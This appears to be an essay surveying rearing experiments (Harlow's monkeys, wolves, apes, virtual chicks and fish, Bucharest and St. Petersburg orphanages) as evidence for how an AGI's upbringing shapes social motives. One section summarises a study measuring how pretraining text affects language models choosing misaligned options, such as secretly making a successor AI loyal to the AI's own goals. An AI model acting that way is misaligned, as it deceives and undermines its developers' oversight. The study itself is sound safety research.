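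Regularly changing an infant's partner may solve the problem of clinging better than reducing contact. Zhang (2017), in *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, cites a study in which infants always had a peer with them but regularly got a new one. They behaved much like monkeys that had grown up with mothers in a complex social group. For infants without a mother, changing companions may be better than having one constant companion.

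### Effects that last and effects that don't

In *Persistent Effects of Peer Rearing on Abnormal and Species-Appropriate Activities* (2016), researchers watched 40 monkeys raised by mothers and 32 raised with two peers and an artificial mother. The monkeys were one to ten years old and lived outdoors in groups of three to eight. In 432 hours of observation, the researchers found no effect of upbringing on friendly or aggressive behaviour. But the monkeys raised with peers, even as adults, showed more abnormal behaviour directed at their own bodies and more abnormal eating and drinking.

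This seems to conflict with the results on rank, possibly because each group in the outdoor study contained only monkeys with the same kind of upbringing. Monkeys raised without mothers may get along well with each other and still lose contests against monkeys that had mothers. The two colonies also differed in which infections they were free of. Still, upbringing can affect one outcome for life while having no detectable effect on another.

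Being raised without a mother may have lasting effects on physical health. Gabriella Conti and colleagues analysed the records of 231 monkeys that a US government laboratory had randomly assigned at birth to be raised by their mothers, with peers, or with artificial mothers and limited peer contact. The monkeys raised without mothers had worse long-term health, and living in a normal social group later did not make up for it. Random assignment and a large sample make this some of the best evidence in the field, though this outcome may not matter to a developer of an AGI without a body.

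### Dividing a mother into smaller parts

A real mother also moves. In 1975 William Mason and Gershon Berkson raised infant monkeys with artificial mothers that were identical except that some moved and others stood still. Most of the infants with a stationary mother developed a lasting habit of rocking themselves, while none of those with a moving mother did. Rocking, one of the best-known signs of deprivation in monkeys, may therefore be a substitute for being carried. The experiment also shows that a dramatic symptom can have a simple, largely nonsocial cause.

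Brunelli and colleagues tested whether it matters if an artificial mother responds to the infant. They gave six infants a woolly cylinder that produced a heartbeat when they pushed a button and a recorded mother's call when they sucked a pacifier. Another six got a cylinder that looked the same but did neither. Each infant also lived with a peer. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups, but an experiment with six animals per group will detect a difference of one standard deviation only about a third of the time. Because the infants lived in pairs, each group had only three independent units. The responsive cylinder could also move more, which would have made any difference hard to interpret.

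The researchers then compared all 12 infants with 10 others that had a small stuffed animal but no cylinder. Infants with a cylinder clung to their partner in 5.6% of the observed intervals, compared with 11.1% for the others, and spent more time foraging and exploring. The two groups were in contact with their partners about equally often, so having an object to hold seems to let infants interact with peers in ways other than clinging. However, the comparison group came from the previous year, so something else in the nursery may have changed.

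Faces may be another component. *Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys* describes a nursery experiment that tested the effect of faces separately from that of touch. For four weeks, 17 infants received standard care, 15 received extra handling from people who covered their faces, and 16 received extra handling along with eye contact and lip-smacking, a friendly monkey gesture. At two months, only the infants that had seen faces looked significantly longer at a video of monkeys than at one of geometric shapes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a significant result in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. But covering the caregivers' faces was a good control, since it removed little besides the facial interaction and kept the touching.

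Harlow's result extends to live mothers, since the female that raises an infant macaque need not be its biological mother or the one that feeds it. In *Training non-lactating rhesus macaques to act as foster mothers*, Coleman and Robertson (2018) trained 11 adult females that had no milk to let infants drink from a bottle at the side of the cage. They successfully placed 27 infants with these females. The fostered infants were less likely than nursery-raised ones to develop repetitive movements such as rocking.

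For some purposes, a young monkey's companion need not be another monkey. *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys* (Wood, Mason and Kenney, 1979) compared monkeys raised outdoors with either dogs or artificial mothers. Between 18 and 30 months of age, the monkeys raised with dogs looked at pictures more often and for longer, and responded more to how new and complex the pictures were. All the monkeys had plenty to look at while growing up, so a dull environment doesn't explain the difference. A dog moves, responds, plays and is warm, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. It also tested curiosity about pictures, which is very different from getting along with other monkeys.

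### Curing the isolates

Harlow and Stephen Suomi found a way to reverse most of the social damage that six months of total isolation does to a monkey, which Harlow had earlier described as permanent. Their 1971 paper describes several attempts with different companions.

| Companion | Accepted gentle contact | Offered increasingly complex play | What the isolates recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal monkeys of the same age | No, they often attacked | Yes | Some play with other isolates after several months |
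| The isolates' own babies | Yes | No | Maternal behaviour, but not sexual behaviour |
| Cloth mothers, then other isolates | Yes | No | Clumsy play that did not improve over six months |
| Normal monkeys three months younger | Yes | Yes | Nearly normal contact and play |

The mothers of the babies in the second row had grown up in isolation, and they often ignored or attacked their babies. Some babies died. The survivors kept trying to reach their mothers' breasts, and from about the fourth month their mothers became gentler. Mothers that came to accept a first baby usually treated later babies well.

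In their last attempt, Harlow and Suomi introduced four males that had spent six months in isolation to four three-month-old females, which they called therapists. Normal monkeys of that age still cling a lot and are too young to be a threat. At first the isolates huddled in a corner, and the therapists came over and clung to them. Within a week, in the home cages, the isolates were clinging back, and a week later they were playing. By the age of one year they were hardly distinguishable from the therapists. Suomi and Harlow published further results in 1972. *Monkey Psychiatrists* likewise reports that most earlier attempts at a cure had failed but that younger therapists succeeded within six months.

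The isolates did more than copy the therapists. Young male monkeys usually wrestle, while females chase each other with little contact. The therapists played like females, but by the end the male isolates mostly wrestled. They were still capable of some normal male behavior after six months of isolation, and needed only the right company to show it.

The therapists' own play became more complex as they grew, so it was never far beyond what the isolates could manage. DeepMind's agents likewise learned more in complex worlds when the difficulty rose with their ability. Harlow and Suomi thought recovery required both gentle contact and play of increasing complexity. The pattern in the table fits this, but the monkeys in different rows also differed in age, sex and type of cage. A proper test would randomly assign similar isolates to companions that offered gentle contact, increasingly complex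 play, both or neither.

These results make it much less likely that the first six months are a critical period, after which supplying a missing experience no longer helps. If Harlow had stopped after trying monkeys of the same age as companions, the failure would have looked like strong evidence for a critical period. In 1975 Melinda Novak and Harlow reported that even monkeys isolated for a full year improved greatly if they first had time to get used to their surroundings and watch the therapist monkeys. Researchers should therefore try several kinds of rescue before concluding that an agent can no longer recover.

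Company in the first six months was also not strictly necessary for normal play at one year, because suitable company later could replace it. Early company still mattered, since repairing the damage took months of carefully chosen companionship. The 1971 paper doesn't show whether the males later mated normally or got along with strangers. With only four isolates, a failure rate of up to 53% would still be plausible even if all of them recovered completely, by the formula given earlier for runs without a failure.

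### Wolves raised with people

Byrnes cites wolves and chimpanzees raised in human homes to argue that a good environment isn't enough without the right drives. A proper test of this has to vary the species and keep the upbringing the same, or at least rule out any difference in upbringing as the explanation for the result.

In 2021, Hannah Salomons and colleagues compared 37 wolf puppies with 44 dog puppies, all between 5 and 18 weeks old. People cared for the wolves around the clock from soon after birth, fed them by hand and slept beside them. The dogs had much less human contact and lived mostly with their mothers and littermates. In one test, a person hid food in one of two bowls and then pointed to it or put a marker next to it. Of 31 dogs, 17 reliably chose the right bowl, while none of 26 wolves did better than chance.

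The wolves spent more time with people than the dogs did, which strengthens the conclusion. If puppies learned to read human gestures just from that contact, the wolves should have done better. The wolves did about as well as the dogs on tests of memory and self-control, so they weren't simply slower to develop. Dogs were about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger, which suggests that domestication changed how attractive or frightening people are to a puppy. This change in drives could affect what a puppy learns from the same experience.

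Other researchers have found that some adult wolves raised by people follow pointing well, so the result doesn't show that wolves can never learn this. Monique Udell and colleagues reported in 2008 that such wolves outperformed some groups of dogs. Dogs may need less experience to learn the same skill, in which case the wolf's different drives would delay learning but not prevent it. The wolves had also left their mothers early, which might have harmed them in a way that extra human contact did not repair. Raising dogs exactly as the wolves were raised would test this.

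### Apes compared with children

Comparisons between apes and children usually have the opposite problem, because the children have had far more of the experience that might help them. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have criticised these studies for years. The children typically come from Western families in which adults constantly point at things and name them, while the apes live in zoos, laboratories or sanctuaries. The apes may also have to follow a gesture through a cage, while a child sits across a table from the experimenter. If the children do better, this could be because of their species, their upbringing or the test.

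A well-known 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tests of space, quantity and cause, but the children did much better on social tests. Defenders of such comparisons, including Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, reply that captive apes often live in social groups and do well on many tests, so captivity has not left them generally impaired.

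That reply answers one objection, but an upbringing could affect social skills without affecting other skills. Heidi Lyn and colleagues reported in 2010 that chimpanzees and bonobos raised among people who used language with them understood human communication better than apes with a standard upbringing. This comparison varies the rearing but not the species, and it supports Leavens and his colleagues. It doesn't show that rearing accounts for the whole gap between apes and children.

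Researchers have also tried giving an ape and a child the same home. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee named Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald, who was a little older. Gua learned to respond to many spoken requests but never learned to speak. Sharing a home removed much of the difference in upbringing, but with only one ape and one child, the Kelloggs could not tell whether the two differed because of their species or as individuals. Gua had also spent her first months in captivity with her mother, and the Kelloggs could not ensure that people responded to her exactly as they did to Donald.

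The group treated as normal in an animal experiment may also lack parts of a normal environment. *Long-Term Evaluation of Abnormal Behavior in Adult Ex-laboratory Chimpanzees* notes that chimpanzees raised by their own mothers also developed abnormal behaviour in captivity. Comparing motherless chimpanzees with these animals can show the effect of having a mother in a laboratory, but it can't show the effect of growing up in the wild.

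A part of the environment that helps one species may not suit another. According to *Learning to Be an Orangutan*, rescue centres often raise orphaned orangutans in groups because peers helped motherless monkeys. But the research on peers used sociable species, whereas orangutans live mostly alone, and there are many stories of bullying in these groups.

### The case against these experiments

Besides taking infants from their mothers, Harlow's laboratory built artificial mothers that shook infants, blew air at them or pushed out brass spikes, and it kept young monkeys in steep-sided chambers to make them depressed. Because females raised in isolation would not mate, the staff restrained some of them in a device so that males could make them pregnant. Many of the abusive mothers described above became pregnant this way.

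Stephens (1986), in *Maternal Deprivation Experiments in Psychology*, reviewed more than 250 studies that had harmed over 7,000 animals. He found only one direct application to human patients, and argued that it worked for reasons other than those the research suggested. He also thought many of the experiments were just sensational illustrations of what studies of children had already shown. Anti-vivisection societies commissioned the report, so it isn't a neutral source. But the experiments were supposed to help people with mental disorders, so their lack of clinical use is a fair complaint.

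Defenders reply that Harlow's conclusions seem obvious only in hindsight. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow’s Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact* credits him with groundbreaking evidence that attachment and touch matter. Zhang says many researchers in the 1950s thought that infants needed their mothers only for food and that too much closeness was harmful, though he adds that the importance of a mother's love now needs no proof.

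Harlow's influence on parents is harder to establish. In an interview with Harvard Medical School, the neuroscientist Margaret Livingstone says that his work and studies of isolated children made people realise how important touch is, and that the new approach had taken over by 1950. But Harlow published *The Nature of Love* in 1958, and in it he cites the psychiatrist John Bowlby, who was already arguing that infants' need for close contact is separate from hunger.

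I think the objection that the results were obvious is largely right about total isolation, since nobody needed to ruin dozens of monkeys to learn that a social animal suffers without company. The objection is less convincing for the finer experiments. Few people would have guessed that movement prevents rocking, or that a younger playmate can rehabilitate an isolated monkey when one of the same age cannot. That doesn't settle whether the knowledge justified the suffering, and the cure is an awkward defence because researchers had caused the condition they cured. The usual scientific argument for using monkeys, that they resemble humans, also strengthens the moral objection, because the more closely their feelings resemble a child's, the harder it is to excuse treating them in ways nobody may treat a child.

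Researchers no longer use total isolation or Harlow's harshest devices, but milder separation continued long after his death in 1981. Scientific American's *Cruel Experiments on Infant Monkeys Still Happen All the Time* describes a US government laboratory under Suomi where infants were taken from their mothers within hours of birth and then spent 22 hours a day alone. *Longitudinal effects of early psychosocial deprivation on macaque executive function* says that new separations for research are now largely prohibited. The study's 21 monkeys, 10 of which had grown up with peers instead of mothers, came to France after their American centre closed. The researchers accepted them because medical researchers would otherwise have killed them for other studies.

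## Raising artificial learners under controlled conditions

Animals and artificial agents, like apes and children, are hard to compare because they have usually learned from very different experiences. Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues at Indiana University avoid this problem by raising animals in a world simple enough to copy. They recreate that world in a video game engine, raise artificial agents in this "digital twin", and give the animals and the agents the same tests.

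Controlled-rearing experiments mostly use newborn chicks, which can walk and live alone from their first day. Chicks also imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it.

### Chicks and their virtual twins

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) copied an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013. Chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week alone in a chamber with screens on two opposite walls. The only object they saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, they could choose which screen to stand beside. In some trials, one screen showed the familiar object and the other was blank. In others, the familiar object, usually seen from a new angle, was paired with an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour.

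The artificial agents had a simulated body, a camera and a curiosity reward for novel or unpredictable sights. They received no reward for staying near the object. The team raised 312 agents, 26 for each combination of three kinds of curiosity and four versions of the chamber. The team stopped the agents' learning before the tests to imitate the end of the period in which chicks can imprint.

| | Chicks | Artificial agents |
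|---|---|---|
| Time near the familiar object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Some agents developed something like imprinting without a built-in drive for it, but most did not. Agents with one kind of curiosity spent an average of 67% of their time near the object, while agents with another kind spent 50%, the same as chance. In the recognition test, 21% of the agents preferred the wrong object, which was shown from the angle they were used to and so looked more like what they had seen before. These agents had apparently learned to recognize a particular view rather than the object itself.

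The chicks and agents were raised in matching surroundings, so a richer environment can't explain the chicks' success. But both chose where to go and look, so an agent that kept facing a blank wall had less experience of the object. The chicks also started with brains that had developed inside the egg.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested whether the chamber offered enough to learn from. They recorded 10,000 images from each version of the virtual chamber and trained neural networks on them, so the networks did not have to control the viewpoint. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's learned features to tell the two objects apart. Five kinds of network averaged between 68.5% and 82.6% accuracy on new angles. The chicks scored 69% on new angles, according to Lee, Gujarathi and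 Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*.

The networks had an advantage in this comparison, because the classifier learned from labelled images of both objects and the chicks had no labels. With the classifier, even an untrained large network scored 76.1%. But training raised a smaller network from 60.1% to 88.9%, and most of the networks the team tested without labels could still tell the objects apart. The chamber therefore contained enough information, and the agents probably failed because of how they explored it and what they learned to do.

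Pandey and colleagues also trained networks on video from cameras that people wore in everyday life. Some networks did better with this video and others with the chamber images, but overall the scores were similar. The networks did not need the thousands of objects and scenes in a natural environment for this test, as long as they had many views of one object.

Chicks need certain visual experiences. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

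### Chicks that never saw anything hidden

People expect a toy that rolls behind a sofa to still be there. Psychologists call this expectation object permanence, and Piaget concluded that babies lack it until they are eight or nine months old. Watching things disappear and come back seems like the experience that would teach it.

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) removed the experience of seeing an object become hidden. For four days, eight chicks saw a virtual object move around a room that contained nothing it could go behind. Then two screens rose from the floor, the object went behind one of them, and the team recorded where each chick waited. In the first minute, all eight spent more time beside the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen moved to the centre, covered the object and carried it back to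 one side. Seven of the eight chicks still chose correctly.

In a second experiment, the team gave chicks evidence against object permanence. Four chicks grew up watching an object go behind one screen and always reappear from behind the other. Four others saw it reappear from behind the same screen. After thousands of these events, all eight chicks still waited beside the screen where the object had disappeared.

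Chicks in the second experiment could have succeeded by going to where they last saw the object. That rule would not have worked in the harder version of the first experiment, because the object was last visible in the centre. But the groups were small, so even eight successes out of eight leave a failure rate of up to 31% plausible.

The results show that chicks don't need to see things hidden and revealed to expect hidden objects to persist, but they may still need other experience. The team reports that chicks raised with objects that jumped from place to place in plain view had impaired object permanence. It also suggests that waves of activity in the retina before hatching, which move smoothly as objects do, prepare the brain to expect lasting objects. Nobody tested this by removing the waves. An artificial agent that starts without anything similar might, unlike a chick, need to see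 objects disappear and return.

Contradicting an experience can be a stronger test than removing it. In the simulated village, researchers could raise one group of agents that never sees anyone help and another that regularly sees villagers refuse to help. If even the second group learned to help strangers, its kindness would not depend on seeing others help.

### Fish that prefer their own group

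The same laboratory has applied its method to social behaviour. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, raised four orange artificial fish in one virtual tank and four blue ones in another. Each fish then chose between an orange group and a blue group. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour. Five spent more than 90% of their time there, and the other three spent 55% to 63%. Real zebrafish in a similar experiment spent about 62% of their time with the familiar kind.

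McGraw and colleagues attribute the preference to reinforcement learning, curiosity and early experience with group members. In this study they varied only the colour of the companions and removed none of these three ingredients. They removed two of them in a later version, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*. The team also considers it important that learning stops before the test.

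| Ingredient | What the team removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | Unknown |
| Curiosity | All but a thousandth of the reward | Most fish developed no group preference |
| Early company | All other fish during training | Little or no group preference |
| An end to learning | Nothing | Unknown, but the team expects the preference to disappear if learning continues |

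An earlier experiment with bird-like agents gave similar results. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, measured each agent's distance from its nearest neighbour and divided the average by the distance expected if they were scattered at random. Agents raised together stayed close to one another, scoring 0.40, while agents raised without companions scored 1.19. Agents raised together with very weak curiosity did not form groups either.

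Both removals have confounds. Curiosity was the fish's only reward, so weakening it left them with almost no reason to learn anything. Another drive might have worked just as well, and the 2024 study found that four different kinds of curiosity all produced grouping. Removing the other fish also removed the only unpredictable thing in the tank. When Lee and colleagues raised agents with a single object that moved at random, the agents came to prefer that object to others of a different colour or shape. So the fish may have needed only something unpredictable to watch.

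The 2023 study's sample is also smaller than it looks, because its eight fish grew up in two tanks and so count as only two independent upbringings. The 2024 study is more convincing because it found the same preference with all four kinds of curiosity.

In *Solving the origins of knowledge*, Justin Wood writes that such models develop social brains "without an innate social-specific code". This need not contradict Byrnes, who thinks an AI needs innate social drives to become kind, because he is concerned with whether an agent cares about others, and the artificial fish show only that it can learn to stay near them. McGraw and colleagues also say they have shown that their ingredients are sufficient, not that they are necessary, so real fish may well use social instincts.

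The fish's preference is a poor model of a moral motive. The fish were rewarded by surprise, regardless of whether a companion was thriving or starving. Groupmates attracted them because they were the hardest things in the tank to predict. If learning had continued, the groupmates would have become predictable and the fish would probably have lost interest. Stopping the learning preserved the preference after the reason for it had gone. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, so this kind of attachment would probably fade.

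The fish also prefer their own group to strangers, which is nearly the opposite of what a developer wants from an agent that should help anyone. Curiosity could still be useful in an upbringing, because it might keep a young agent near people long enough for its social drives to take effect. An extra training target similarly made DeepMind's agents notice the expert.

A learner's body also affects the result. Real fish swam both side by side and in line, while the artificial fish swam mostly in line, probably because their single camera faced forwards. In *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence* (2026), Samantha Wood attributes what such agents learn partly to their suitable bodies. An AGI without a human body might behave differently from a human even if its upbringing were otherwise human.

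### Text as an upbringing

A language model's early environment consists mostly of text. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In post-training, developers teach it to act as a helpful assistant. Researchers can remove one kind of text from the collection, train a model on the rest, and see how it turns out. To study language learning, for example, they train models only on speech addressed to children.

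Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. They compared four versions of a fairly small model. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced stories about evil machines and most discussion of AI with more of the remaining text. They trained the other two on ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

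The models then answered 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first set of questions below, but the team wrote no documents for the second set.

| Text about AI | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
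|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI. When the team did both, the model did about as well as with the good examples alone. Removing the discussion was therefore useful mainly when the good examples were absent, just as the effect of removing a caregiver in a village depends on whether peers are present.

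Each version took about 20,000 hours of processor time to train, so the team trained each only once. The drop from 45% to 9% is too large to be explained by the random seed, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be chance. The rise did not appear in the second set of questions, and random guessing would score 50%. The filter also removed favourable text about AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the unfavourable text. Choosing the better of two written answers is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

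The effect of the good examples survived post-training. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model that had read extra bad examples made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They cite Maini and colleagues, who found in 2025 that some toxic text in pretraining can lead to safer models. Researchers who remove harmful material should therefore test the model again after post-training, because the benefit of removing it may appear larger before post-training than after.

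The good examples did not have to come early. After post-training, models that had seen them throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen them only in the last 1% of pretraining.

### Why missing text is different from missing company

These results might suggest that a developer could replace an AGI's missing companions with stories about kind ones. That may work for a language model, because it learns to predict what a character would do. When a prompt describes it as an AI assistant, it uses descriptions of AI systems as evidence about how to continue. Without them, it has to rely on descriptions of other characters.

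A reward-driven agent can also learn from text what kind people do, but it won't want to do the same unless its reward function gives it a reason to. On Byrnes's account, a story, like a video, might trigger Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward. An agent that grew up on stories alone might accurately predict what kind people do and still not care what anyone thought of it.

Removing an agent's companions also changes more than removing text does. Tice and colleagues could replace the documents they removed and keep the amount of text the same. But an agent's experience depends on what it does, so losing its companions changes much of what else it experiences.

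Late repair may also be harder. A language model cannot avoid the documents in its training data, which may be one reason a small dose at the end worked so well. An agent raised in isolation might avoid other agents when it finally meets them, as Harlow's monkeys did.

Researchers could test whether stories and company have different effects by giving agents the same social drives and raising them with stories about kindness, live company, both or neither. They would then measure how well each agent predicts kind behaviour and, separately, whether it helps when helping requires giving something up. If stories improve only the predictions, experiments on pretraining text will be a poor guide to how much company an AGI needs.

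## Orphanage studies and the separation of causes that occur together

Children have all the social drives that Byrnes hopes to copy, and millions of them have grown up without parts of an ordinary childhood. Groark, Groza and colleagues (2012) estimate in *The Development and Care of Institutionally Reared Children* that two to eight million children live in institutions such as orphanages. These children average more than one standard deviation below others in growth and mental development. In six studies of how they behaved when a favourite caregiver left and came back, 73% had no coherent way of coping, which psychologists call disorganised attachment.

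A typical orphanage has six to eight children per caregiver. The caregivers keep changing, talk little and seldom respond to what a child does. In the worst orphanages, children also lack food, medicine, toys and safety. Many children had problems before they arrived, such as a low birth weight or a mother who drank during pregnancy. As with Harlow's isolation chambers, researchers can't tell from bad outcomes which loss did the damage.

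Some orphanages deprive children of more than others do. Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues (2011) describe three levels of deprivation proposed by the psychologist Megan Gunnar. At the first, children lack health care, food, stimulation and relationships. At the second, they lack stimulation and relationships, and at the third, they lack only lasting relationships. Comparing orphanages at different levels could narrow down which deprivations cause harm, but few researchers have measured conditions systematically, and the orphanages are often in different countries.

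Statistics can help separate two causes only if they sometimes occur apart. If r is the correlation between two components, estimating the effect of one while controlling for the other takes about this many times as many children as it would if they were unrelated:

1 / (1 − r²)

If two causes have a correlation of 0.8, estimating their separate effects takes about 2.8 times as many children as it would if they were uncorrelated, for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.95, it takes about 10 times as many. If the two always occur together, no number of children is enough.

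### Foster families in Bucharest

Zeanah and colleagues (2003) described the design of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project and asked which ingredients are crucial to recovery from early deprivation, but the trial tested all the ingredients of a good foster family together. The team screened 187 children under three in six Romanian institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They then drew slips of paper from a hat to assign 68 children to foster care and 68 to care as usual, which at first usually meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had very little foster care, so the team recruited 56 families. Social workers visited them regularly and encouraged the foster parents to commit emotionally to the child.

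*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines 7,088 observations made between 30 months and 18 years of age. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of foster care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 higher | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 higher | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| EEG alpha power | 0.06 higher | −0.16 to 0.29 |
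| Signs of reactive attachment disorder | 0.61 lower | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| Signs of disinhibited social engagement disorder | 0.35 lower | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | 0.22 lower | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| Aggression and similar problems | 0.15 lower | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Signs of ADHD | 0.05 lower | −0.15 to 0.24 |

Children with reactive attachment disorder rarely seek or accept comfort when they are upset, while those with disinhibited social engagement disorder are too ready to approach strangers. The large effects on both disorders matter most for an upbringing meant to produce social motives. But the researchers assessed these disorders by interviewing caregivers, and foster parents may describe a child more favourably than orphanage staff do. They measured IQ and growth directly, which avoids this problem.

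The trial found no clear effect on EEG alpha power, which is the share of the brain's resting electrical activity in a certain frequency range. However, the confidence interval includes effects as large as the one on growth.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the foster children did better because they were healthier to begin with, but it doesn't show which part of foster care helped them. A foster family provided a familiar caregiver, more attention, more conversation, fewer competing children and home cooking, all at once. Any of these could have raised IQ, and different ones may have affected different outcomes.

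Comparisons within the foster group give some evidence about which parts matter. By the last assessment, 37 of 65 foster children had left their original foster family. In adolescence, those who had stayed scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity, and had fewer psychological problems. In 2021, Guyon-Harris and colleagues also reported that better early caregiving predicted more consistent competence from middle childhood to adolescence. But nobody assigned stability or quality at random. The children's temperament may explain these results, since foster families may have been less able to keep difficult children and may have given easy children better care. The children who later lost their placements had been similar to the others at the start of the trial, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

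### When the control children also found families

Under the researchers' policy of noninterference, control children could leave institutions to return to their parents, be adopted or enter government foster care (Niu, Buzzell and colleagues, 2024, *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*). By age 18, all but 13 had moved to a family.

The main analysis nevertheless compares children by their original assignment, which statisticians call intention to treat. If it had compared children by where they ended up living, the healthiest children might have found families most easily, and the benefit of random assignment would have disappeared. But following the original assignment changes what the trial estimates. If a family helps equally at any age, then roughly:

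difference between groups = effect of a family × (share of foster group in families − share of control group in families)

Suppose living in a family adds 10 IQ points. If all the foster children and none of the control children have families, the groups differ by 10 points. If 55 of the 68 control children (81%) also have families, the difference is 1.9 points. The trial therefore probably underestimates how much better it is to grow up in a family than in an institution.

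The difference stayed about the same size from 30 months to 18 years, although by the same formula it should have shrunk as control children moved into families and foster children lost their placements. The assumption that a family helps equally at any age is therefore probably wrong. Joining a family later may not fully make up for not having one earlier. Or, as the *Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis* suggests, an early family may lead to other good experiences that maintain the difference. For example, a toddler who learns to talk earlier might get more out of school.

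Foster care did not undo all the harm. On a 12-point scale of irritability at age 16, Niu and colleagues found averages of 3.82 in the control group, 2.59 in the foster group and 1.29 among community children who had never lived in an institution. Foster care closed about half the gap. However, children were not randomly assigned to the community group, so some of the remaining gap may have causes from before birth.

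### How much the age of placement mattered

In 2007, *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* reported that the children who entered foster care youngest gained the most, and suggested a sensitive period for cognitive development. The later analysis also found that early placement was associated with a higher IQ and more alpha power. But the association with IQ, growth and brain activity combined weakened from 0.23 standard deviations at 42 months to 0.18 at age eight and 0.09 at sixteen, when it was no longer significant. The association with psychological problems was clear only in early childhood.

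The later results are consistent with children mostly recovering from a delay of a few months, though researchers who had stopped at 42 months might have concluded that the damage was permanent. The results don't show that timing is unimportant, because all the foster children had a family by 33 months. Children who entered foster care later had also usually spent longer in an institution, so the trial can't separate the effect of age from that of time spent there.

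### The dispute over the trial's ethics

The main ethical objection is that researchers already had good reason to think families were better than institutions, so they should not have assigned children to one or the other at random. Doctors usually require uncertainty about which treatment is better before they randomise patients. The trial's defenders reply that the control children were no worse off, because without the trial they would have had no foster family either, and no child stayed in an institution for the sake of the study.

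Joseph Millum and Ezekiel Emanuel defended the trial along these lines in *Science* in 2007. In 2009 Franklin Miller described it as a demonstration project, meant partly to persuade officials who doubted that foster care would work in Romania. I find this defence convincing for a country with almost no foster families, but it would not justify the trial in a country that could easily provide them. Letting control children leave also made the trial more ethical, but it made the estimate harder to interpret.

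Researchers can ethically test one component of children's care by improving that part of a poor orphanage and leaving the rest as it was, but not by making a child's care worse.

### Three orphanages in St. Petersburg

An American and Russian team came close to doing this between 2000 and 2005. *The Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development* (Groark, McCall and colleagues) describes three orphanages, known as Baby Homes, for children up to four years old. Food, medicine, safety, toys and the number of staff were adequate by American standards, which rules out several explanations that remain possible for other orphanages.

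However, the children had almost no relationships with caregivers. Staff worked shifts of up to 24 hours followed by days off, and children moved to a new group at about 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. A child could meet 60 to 100 caregivers in two years and rarely saw the same one two days running. In three hours of observation, caregivers talked to children for only 12.6 minutes, and they left babies crying for 10 to 12 minutes at a time. Some caregivers kept their distance to spare themselves and the children the pain of separation.

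One home received training and structural changes, one received training only, and the third continued as before. The training took 25 working days and taught caregivers to be warmer, respond to children and let them lead in play. The structural changes divided each group of 12 to 14 children in two and gave each half two primary caregivers, at least one of whom was there every day. Children also no longer moved to new groups as they grew older. With these changes, children met about 32 caregivers in 19 months, according to Groark and McCall (2011) in *Improving Institutions*. That is still far more than children usually have in a family.

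In the home with both interventions, the average developmental quotient (mental age divided by actual age, times 100) rose from 57 to 92. Children also grew more, although the researchers had not changed their diet, which suggests that too little food was not the only reason for their small size. But the babies may have eaten more of the same food, because caregivers in the new, mixed-age groups could spend more time feeding each baby. Feeding had previously taken as little as four and a half minutes.

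*Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience* (Hawk, McCall and colleagues, 2018) gives a more detailed comparison. The table shows the average monthly change in test scores for children who had never lived with a family. The scores are adjusted for age, so a change of zero means the children progressed at the normal rate from a low starting point.

| Skill | Neither intervention | Training only | Training and structural changes |
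|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional | −2.20 | 1.13 | 3.14 |
| Communication | −2.67 | −0.15 | 1.77 |
| Cognitive, relative to the first home | 0 | 3.22 | 1.91 |

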